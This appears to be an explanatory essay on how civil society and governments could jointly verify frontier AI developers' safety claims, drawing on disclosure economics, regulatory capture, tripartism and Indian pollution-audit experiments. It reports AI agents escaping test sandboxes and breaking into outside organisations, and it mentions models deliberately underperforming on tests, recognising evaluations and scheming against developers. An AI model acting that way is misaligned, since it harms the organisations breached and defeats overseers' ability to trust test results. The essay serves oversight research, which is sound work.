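# Joint verification of frontier AI developers by civil society and government

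## Who makes claims about frontier AI, and who checks them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. They make many claims about the safety and security of those systems, and people outside the companies mostly have no way to check them. For example, a developer might say that its test agents, which are AI models that work through tasks by themselves using software tools, cannot reach the internet. Developers try to seal off the machines on which they test agents because some of the tests are hacking exercises.

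Even a sincere company can be wrong about its own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. According to the company's statement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), a configuration error had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) adds that the earliest cases dated back to April. Anthropic found them in late July by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. It began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

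The statement was false for about three months, while the people responsible for it apparently believed it. Involving an outside firm did not prevent the error, which arose from a misunderstanding between that firm and the developer. At least two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so much of what the public knows about the episode is itself a developer's claim.

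Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would have been a quicker and more telling check for an outsider than reading a sample of test transcripts. The most serious of the three incidents involved four runs, and a reader who drew 1,000 of the 141,006 sessions at random would have had only about a 3% chance of drawing any of the four. To rely on the web page test, the outsider would still need to know that the company had listed all of its test machines, a difficulty that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the completeness problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The outsider would also need to repeat the test, because engineers change configurations.

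### Four kinds of claim

Developers' claims fall roughly into four kinds: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work, and what the company does internally.

Claims about capability may be positive (the model solves a certain share of a set of programming problems) or negative (it cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon). An outsider with ordinary access can test a positive claim by setting problems and counting the correct answers, as long as the problems are new, since the model may have seen published ones in training. Negative claims are harder to test because a failed attempt shows only that the model did not do the task with those instructions, those tools and that amount of computing. A more skilled tester might have got more out of it. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become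 more likely as systems improve. Good evidence for a negative claim therefore consists largely of a record of how hard competent testers tried to get the model to do the task.

A model's capabilities don't show how it tends to behave, since a model may be able to deceive its users but hardly ever do so. Measuring a tendency means estimating how often the behaviour occurs across many situations that resemble real use. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. After a thousand trials with no cases, the rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 cases a day in a product that handles a million tasks daily.

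That calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, among the limits of examining only the finished product. The model's written reasoning helps a great deal in checking this kind of claim, as do checkpoints (saved versions from earlier in training) that show when a behaviour first appeared.

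Safeguards are the measures that developers put around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, software that monitors agents, and sealed-off test machines. The natural way to test them is to make a determined attempt to defeat them. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's computer system with its consent, looking for unexpected failures and combining small weaknesses into larger ones. A checklist would miss most of these. But a failed attack has the same defect as a capability test that fails, so a reader needs to know who attacked, for how long, with how much knowledge of the defence, and whether they attacked the version now in use.

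Companies also make claims about their own conduct, including how they protect their models from theft, what they do with unreleased models, and who can halt a launch. Testing the finished model reveals almost nothing about these. Apollo's examples are whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo thinks some of the most serious risks may arise during internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work, often long before the public can use it. The evidence about a company's conduct consists of logs, minutes, internal messages and interviews with staff, and probably no one could gather it well without spending time inside the company.

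The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, how much computing hardware a developer uses, where that hardware is, and where the training data came from. But it finds current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for verifying those workings to anyone else.

These kinds overlap in practice. "Our test agents cannot reach the internet" is a claim about a safeguard, but a network configuration setting, the sort of detail found in internal records, refuted it.

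### Developers, civil society and governments

Developers have the models, the checkpoints, the training logs and the staff who remember what happened. They also have some fair reasons for not publishing all of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But developers have a conflict of interest, because a company that wants to release a model by a certain date also decides whether the model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

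Civil society here means people and organisations outside both the state and the companies, such as nonprofit evaluators, watchdogs, academics, unions and journalists. They bring expertise and some independence, and they can tell the public what they find. Five organisations come up often.

- METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' own risk reports.
- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
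- Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining how AI models behave.
- Redwood Research is a safety nonprofit. It and METR each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on how to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It runs pilot projects but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

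Evaluators can be independent of AI developers to different degrees. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names the institute's donors and notes that none provides a majority of its funding. The donors include current and former employees of frontier companies, but no executives. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered the institute credits for using their models. Accepting free credits creates a much weaker tie to a developer than accepting fees, but it is still a tie. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators across the field depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

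Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic says an evaluator needs: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. An evaluator can bring the first two. The weakness is that, without a law, the developer can grant or withhold the other two.

A government can demand documents, require reports, and fine a company that lies in them. Its security services may also hold classified knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers that testers need to judge how dangerous a given answer from a model is.

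The two government bodies that do most of the testing are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have so far worked by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed, but they doubt that governments should do most of the auditing. They argue that most states struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists and to match the pace of the industry, and that concentrating oversight in one institution is unwise. They propose that private bodies carry out the audits while governments set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, much as in financial auditing.

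Many of the people who signed that paper work for private evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the point about staffing seems sound. The UN brief gives another reason for caution about governments, which is that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority. A state that wants its own companies to win a race has a stake in the results when it examines them.

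In joint verification, civil society and a government each supply evidence, access or enforcement to check the same claims. A nonprofit might find a discrepancy that a regulator then investigates with powers the nonprofit lacks, or a regulator might require a company to admit an evaluator it would rather keep out.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

People in the field often use "verification", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and their example of a property is a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment covers either or both.

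An audit is a formal, systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. *Frontier AI auditing*, in the paper's sense, also requires the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

Someone who measures how often the test agents try to leave their machine is evaluating them. Someone who checks whether the machine has any route to the internet is verifying the claim. An auditor would examine the whole arrangement, including who approves the configuration and what happens after a mistake, and state how much confidence the findings deserve.

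The paper's definition of verification allows a company to verify its own claims. Outsiders also need the evidence to be not fully under the company's control. Ruling out even partial control would exclude almost all the evidence that evaluators now use. For example, an evaluator may design a test alone but run it on a model that the company hosts, trusting that it is the model the company says it is.

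Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level corresponds to the best practice of 2025. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

### From the 2020 report to the first embedded evaluators

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) is an early and full treatment of the idea of approaching AI safety through checkable statements. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and had more than fifty authors from universities, civil society and companies. It started from the many ethics principles that AI organisations had been publishing. These were not binding, and outsiders had difficulty telling whether a company was following them.

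"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This standard is modest because it doesn't require mathematical proof. The paper described ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, of which four were institutional (the first was outside auditing), three were in software and three were in hardware.

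They were tentative about auditing. They could imagine at least four forms: an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, auditing wholly within government, auditing by private expert organisations, and internal audits with some results made public. They wrote that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems, and they recommended a task force to look into the options. They also insisted that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

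By December 2025, a small field of outside evaluation of frontier AI existed. Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in their 2026 paper and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Assessments covered a single point in time, looked mainly at models and seldom at companies, and were done under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely saw. Full frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. At AVERI's launch, Brundage noted that many related bills were circulating in the United States and a few somewhat related laws were coming into force.

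Access then widened quickly. Giving auditors privileged access to private information had been only a proposal in 2020, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team the access of an employee, or close to it. Infobae puts the team at six researchers. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this as valuable work but considers it less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. An evaluator who works inside a developer in this way, with access to internal systems, records or staff, is called an embedded evaluator.

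Both companies gave outsiders access voluntarily and can later narrow it. Evaluators will at some point publish findings that a developer dislikes, and governments change their priorities, sometimes abruptly. This raises the questions of what checking by civil society and government together adds to what either could establish alone, and what keeps a joint arrangement going once the parties fall out.

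## Theory: why one checker is not enough

### The disclosure argument

Outside checks would matter less if developers had good reason to publish unfavourable results themselves. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who knows a product's quality may disclose it even when it is poor, because buyers will take silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have each measured the share of attacks their safeguards block, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Customers know the five results but not which developer got which. If no developer publishes, customers expect each one's safeguards to block the average, 50%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that the other three average 30%, so the developer with 50% publishes too. The remaining two average 20%, so the developer with 30% publishes. Customers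 then know that the last developer's result is 10%, even if it never publishes. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument relies on customers being able to trust what a developer publishes. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* (Smith) notes that models of voluntary disclosure assume that whatever a firm discloses is true, perhaps because an auditor certifies it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) made a similar assumption and treated it as needing some defence, since many other studies assumed that nobody would believe a manager's bare announcement. Without this assumption, the developer with 10% can announce 90%. Customers then have no reason to believe the developer that really has 90%, and silence no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage. So the argument can't show that verification is unnecessary, because it only works where somebody can already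 verify the claims.

It also fails if customers are unsure whether a developer has a result at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's earnings. In his model, outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing. Suppose the example also included five developers that have never run the test and cannot prove that they have no results, and whose safeguards also average 50%. The developers with 90%, 70% and 50% still publish, but the other two can now hide among these five. Customers who reason correctly will credit each silent developer with (5 × 50 + 30 + 10) / 7, or about 41%, which is more than the 30% and 10% that the two hiding developers scored.

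Frontier AI probably resembles this second case. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run. Sometimes the developer does not know what its own tests recorded, as with the Anthropic break-ins. A developer with a good result may also stay silent for fear of helping attackers.

These failures call for different remedies. A competent evaluator can make an announced result believable, often without publishing the sensitive parts. It is harder for the evaluator to find out which results the developer has left out, because the developer decides what to show it. A government can require developers to run certain tests and to keep a record of every test they run. If the law only required them to publish the results they had, a developer that feared a bad result would have a reason not to run the test. But the government then needs someone who can tell whether the tests were any good.

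### Leverage over evaluators

An evaluator that relies on a developer's permission risks losing access if it publishes an embarrassing finding in full, although doing so would inform the public and help the evaluator's reputation. If it estimates the chance of exclusion as *q* and the value of future access as *V*, it has a reason to soften the finding whenever *qV* exceeds the value of being candid this time. Even an entirely public-spirited evaluator can reason this way, since *V* includes all the good that its later findings might do.

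A developer that can end an evaluator's access does not need to threaten the evaluator to influence it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe the same kind of unspoken power in *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments regulate business, where they argue that regulators should keep their sanctions in the background. In their example, an employer gives a worker $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. Both know that she could punish the worker for stealing the money, and the arrangement works better if she never mentions it.

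Reputation limits this leverage. An evaluator known for softening its findings loses the credibility that made it worth admitting, and a developer that expels a critic may look as if it has something to hide. Both limits depend on outsiders noticing. Outsiders are likely to notice an expulsion, but much less likely to notice that a developer let a contract lapse, that an evaluator chose not to write a paragraph, or that the developer cut one under a redaction right (a contractual right to remove material before publication).

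*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine cases from other industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want to be chosen again, but have to earn it through the quality of their work. These are idealised types drawn from earlier research, and the study did not measure how well the nine regimes performed. Still, it suggests that who appoints a private auditor may matter as much as whether the auditor is private.

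Money creates a similar dependence. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is funded by a trust to which only Meta contributes. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the board says that this has not compromised its independence but considers it a vulnerability. A founding member is not a neutral judge of the board's independence. The article proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could cut off funding to the body that oversees it.

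### What can go wrong with a government checker

A government can overcome some of these problems by compelling a company to cooperate, but it has weaknesses of its own. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes regulatory capture as the undue influence of an industry over its regulators, and traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Bribery is the crudest route to capture, but Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) points to another, officials' growing reliance on industry for data, information and cooperation. CAISI and UK AISI are exposed to this kind of reliance insofar as they test by agreement, because a developer can threaten their access much as it can threaten a nonprofit's.

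A close relationship with industry can also help regulators. An engineer from a developer may be the only person who can explain to an official why a proposed test would measure the wrong thing. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that scholars should ask when a close relationship serves the public instead of condemning all such relationships as capture. She treats this as an empirical question, which seems right.

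That example also shows how much depends on expertise. Stein and colleagues give what they call a rough first estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They still want public bodies directly involved in the safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the stakes are high. They would leave most other auditing to private firms under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger share of the work inside the companies. Under both proposals, the state must know enough to supervise audits that others carry out.

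A government may also be the developer's customer. Just Security recounts a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which classified the company as a "supply chain risk" after its chief executive resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators suspected political retaliation. The US military had already used one of the company's models in operations in Venezuela and Iran. A government in this position has reason to overlook faults in a model it wants to keep using, and to exaggerate them when it wants to punish the developer. Readers of an official finding would have trouble telling whether it had done either.

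### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite point out that capture grows under the same conditions as good regulation. In an example they borrow from the political scientist John Scholz, a flexible agency and a willing firm can together remove 100 tons of sulphur pollution a year, which costs the firm $2 million. If they fight over the letter of the rules, the firm removes only 75 tons and pays $3 million. But each can gain in the short run by exploiting the other. A firm that cheats a flexible agency removes 50 tons and pays only $1 million, while an agency that makes extra demands of a cooperative firm gets 125 tons removed and costs the firm $4 million.

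Cooperation can survive if the two sides expect to keep meeting, because each can then retaliate if the other cheats, but repeated meetings also give them time to trade favours. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that regulators were more cooperative when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited many of those inspectors from the industry. This result could reflect cooperation or capture. Frontier AI has few firms and a small pool of specialists, so we can reasonably expect a lot of both. The usual remedies for capture, rotating inspectors and restricting their discretion, tend to destroy cooperation as well.

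Their alternative is tripartism, which makes a public interest group a full third player alongside the agency and the firm. The group and all its members receive all the information the regulator has. The group takes part in negotiations between the agency and the firm, and it has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. The right to sue is meant mainly to make the other two listen to the group in negotiations, since Ayres and Braithwaite expect a group with real influence to treat court as a last resort.

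Tripartism makes capture harder because the firm must win over every player that could enforce the law. Suppose that escaping enforcement is worth $10 million to a firm, and that winning over any one player costs $3 million (both figures are invented). The firm would profit from capturing a lone regulator, but capturing a regulator and three groups would cost $12 million, more than the firm would gain. Some campaigners will not give way at any price, and a firm that meets one has wasted whatever it spent on the others. Having a group involved also helps an honest regulator to be strict without damaging its relationship with the firm, because the firm can see that the group would act if the regulator did not.

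Ayres and Braithwaite accept that firms can capture groups too, and that a guardian added to watch the group could also be captured. They want the group's position to be contestable, so that rivals can compete for its seat and its members can vote out leaders who have sold out. The idea comes from economics, where a firm with no current competitors may still keep prices low for fear of attracting one. Their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991) gives the example of an Australian consumer federation that had the resources to sit on only about 50 standard-setting committees at once. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which reminded the committee that it could still turn up. The article also discusses ways of choosing the group. For example, political parties might name their preferred groups in their election platforms, or citizens might receive vouchers to assign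 to groups, with the state favouring those that collected the most.

Another worry is zealotry, where a group attacks even firms that cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion breeds zealotry. In their model, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does best by always assuming the worst. Its leaders also have only symbolic victories to show their members. Scholz, however, found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may well cause complaints. The workplace studies that Ayres and Braithwaite cite suggest that weakness, disorganisation and apathy are more serious problems than zealotry. In one, managers on a safety committee sometimes just announced what the rules required, and the workers deferred to them.

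Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical, and critics doubt that it would work with real interest groups. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underrate the many subtle ways such groups exert influence, and that giving these groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law review article, concludes that such arrangements work only in narrow conditions, when the issues are local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups can keep fringe groups out. In *Responsive Regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite still maintains that without some third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

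The conditions in *Empowering Stakeholders* are a problem for frontier AI, which is not a local issue. They also conflict with contestability, because a process that lets incumbents exclude fringe groups may let them exclude honest rivals. Secrecy makes this worse, because Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a group's ordinary members seeing the same information as the regulator, and no government would tell a campaign group's whole membership the details of how a model helps with biological weapons. A version for AI would probably have to admit a few vetted evaluators and keep them contestable by other means, such as fixed terms or publication of their methods. It is unclear whether this would discipline them as well as an informed membership would.

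The civil society checker would also need money. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism will not work where the weaker party lacks power and information, and they want the state to pay for technical help. American utility regulation does something similar through intervenor compensation, which lets outside groups recover the costs of taking part in proceedings. Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* finds that effective programmes can improve the evidence before the regulator, although the Fund, as an advocacy organisation, has an interest in that conclusion.

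### How much a clean report should reassure

The value of a second checker depends heavily on what it sees. Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 safety claims are false, and that a true claim never yields an adverse finding. An evaluator that detects 20% of the false claims catches 60 and misses 240. It gives clean reports to those 240 and to the 700 true claims, so 240 of its 940 clean reports, or 25.5%, are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the probability that a claim is false only slightly, from 30% to 25.5%.

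Let *p* be the prior chance that a claim is false, and *d* the share of false claims that the evaluator detects and reports. After a clean report, the chance that the claim is false is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The table applies this formula to several arrangements.

| Arrangement | False claims with a clean result | Chance that a claim with a clean result is false |
|---|---|---|
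| Evaluator detects 20% | 300 × 0.8 = 240 | 240 / 940 = 25.5% |
| Evaluator detects 80% | 300 × 0.2 = 60 | 60 / 760 = 7.9% |
| Evaluator detects 80%, but the developer suppresses half of its adverse findings | 300 × 0.6 = 180 | 180 / 880 = 20.5% |
| Evaluator detects 80%, and an independent state check detects 50% | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 30 / 730 = 4.1% |
| The same two checks, but the company chose the same evidence for both | 60 | 60 / 760 = 7.9% |

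Suppression removes most of the benefit of having a good evaluator, and a reader who does not know about it will believe the risk is 7.9% when it is really 20.5%. A state check helps more when there is suppression. If it is independent and detects half of false claims, it lowers the risk from 20.5% to 11.4% (90 / 790).

The last row of the table covers the case where the 60 false claims got past the evaluator because of the evidence the company chose to show. A state team that looks at the same evidence will miss the same 60, however skilled it is. For example, two teams reading the same sample of Anthropic's test transcripts would both have missed whatever the sample left out. Real cases will usually fall in between. If the state catches one in ten of the claims that the evaluator missed, the chance falls only from 7.9% to 7.2%. It therefore matters more that the two checkers get their evidence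 in different ways than that they are separate organisations.

The assumption that true claims never yield adverse findings is generous to the checkers. If an evaluator that detects 80% of false claims also wrongly faulted 5% of true ones, it would produce 240 correct adverse findings and 35 mistaken ones, so about one in eight would be wrong. Developers therefore have a fair case for a chance to reply before publication, which is much weaker than a right to suppress findings.

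### When concealment pays

Detection also matters before anyone makes a claim, because the prospect of it can deter concealment. A company that cares only about money will conceal a problem unless *dF* > *G*, where *d* is now the chance that someone detects and reports the problem, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from concealment.

Fines vary by statute, but suppose a fine is $1 million and hiding a fault lets a company launch on time, which is worth $100 million to it. Then the fine cannot deter concealment even if detection is certain. With an 80% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $125 million to deter concealment.

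Now suppose that public exposure would also cost the company $200 million in cancelled contracts and lost customers. If an evaluator detects and publishes 80% of such faults, the expected loss is 0.8 × $201 million, or about $161 million, and concealment no longer pays. If the developer can suppress half of the findings, the expected loss falls to about $80 million, and concealment pays again. An independent state check that catches and publishes half of the remaining faults restores deterrence, because it raises the chance of exposure to 70% and the expected loss to about $141 million. If the state instead keeps its findings confidential and only imposes the fine, it adds just $0.3 million to the $80 million. In this example, nearly all of the deterrence comes from publicity, and the state contributes mainly by making findings that the company cannot suppress.

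Ayres and Braithwaite describe something similar among British water pollution inspectors, whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins had studied. The fines were trivial, so the inspectors stressed the humiliation of a court appearance and the bad publicity. This worked partly by bluff, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would last in a more litigious country such as the United States. They thought even less of the American workplace safety agency's frequent "flea-bite fines", which did little to deter firms but annoyed them enough to spoil cooperation.

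Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a ladder of sanctions that begins with persuasion and ends with the loss of the company's licence, so that a regulator always has a believable next step. One intermediate step is a form of verification. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers, who investigated the firms and published reports on their misconduct. But Ayres and Braithwaite also cite economic work in which compliance falls once the law becomes strict enough to threaten firms' survival, since a firm that expects ruin either way has little reason to obey.

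The deterrence condition also describes only companies that calculate whether breaking a law would be profitable. Many firms obey laws they would profit from breaking, and others break laws through poor management. The misconfigured tests at Anthropic look like a failure of management, and no penalty for concealment could have deterred a mistake that the company had not noticed. A penalty for the mistake itself might even have discouraged the voluntary search of Anthropic's own records that uncovered the break-ins. A law that punishes hiding such discoveries but treats prompt reports leniently gives a company less reason to avoid searching.

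## Experiments on auditors' incentives and access

Stein and colleagues' comparison of auditing regimes suggested that an auditor's leniency depends on who appoints it. Economists have tested that idea on real auditors, though of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat rather than of AI developers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports.

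*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes conversations in which the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

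The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. These colleges could not audit plants of this type, so they did not compete with the auditors.

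In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

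The table gives the share of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to pass a plant without attracting attention would probably invent a number in this range.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, although the table shows that auditors still made up some readings.

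The higher fee might have drawn better auditors to the new system, but the researchers could check this because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, so firms were reporting differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work.

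Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

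Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those where it was above ten times. More honest reporting changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the plant could expect the regulator to act on it.

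The experiment cannot show which part of the new system caused its effects, because every plant under that system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can pocket the money. An auditor who faces back-checks but isn't randomly assigned still wants a reputation for leniency, because plants will choose next year's auditor. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

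The evidence on accuracy pay is weaker. When accuracy pay began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But because this is a comparison over time, anything else that changed for those plants then could also explain the rise. The experiment therefore supports a central fund for auditors, like those some people now propose for AI, only if someone other than the audited company assigns the auditors and their work is checked.

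The package also did nothing about missing audits. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report, although failure to file could in theory lead to closure. Some of these plants had shut down or disputed that the scheme applied to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system especially dirty plants were among those that did not file, as Dye's model of disclosure would predict.

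The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Where a state should look

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator normally decided where to send inspectors, and it focused on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. The researchers randomly chose half of the 960 plants in the experiment, roughly doubled their rate of inspection, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

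Extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, reports that plants just above the legal limit moved to just below it, with no large reductions elsewhere. The extra visits found many more plants at over one or two times the limit, but no more at over five or ten times. The regulator already visited many of the worst offenders often and seldom penalised anyone else, so the average plant had little to fear from another inspection.

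To estimate the value of the regulator's judgement, the researchers modelled how plants respond to inspections and penalties. They calculated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from simulations, so it is less secure than the experimental result. It depends, for example, on officials having treated bad readings the same way regardless of the plant's group. The researchers had not told those officials which group each report came from, and in their *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) they found no significant difference in how officials followed up.

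The supplement also covers a cheaper intervention, a letter sent to some plants shortly before the final survey to remind them of their duty to meet the limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

The regulator's judgement also had limits. Microeconomic Insights notes that an inspector cannot work out a plant's yearly pollution from a couple of roughly half-hour visits, and suggests stronger audits or sensors that send readings to the regulator continuously. An American conference paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, suggests that regulators elsewhere could also make better choices about where to inspect. It used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from a safety inspection, and estimated that the federal workplace safety agency could avert 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects without spending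 more.

Random checks worked in the first experiment but did little in the second because they served different purposes. In the first, the back-checks were used to police auditors, each of whom took many readings. With a 20% chance of a back-check on each visit, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have about an 89% chance of being back-checked on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the checks fall independently). In the second, inspectors were looking for a few extreme polluters among hundreds of plants, and random visits are an inefficient way to find something rare.

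A state could afford to inspect every frontier AI developer, so it would mostly have to choose which systems, records and periods to examine within each company. The Anthropic break-ins show how useful a lead can be, since the company found them only after learning from OpenAI's disclosure what kind of event to look for. Staff, outside researchers and journalists can also provide leads, since they may notice things that a regulator would not.

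A new AI regulator would lack the inspection records and local knowledge that made the Gujarat regulator's choices valuable, so its own judgement would be less useful at first. Inspecting only where it already has suspicions would also be unwise, because it would miss problems that nobody has thought of. Keeping a small share of inspections random would help show how much the targeted ones miss.

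### Auditing games with language models

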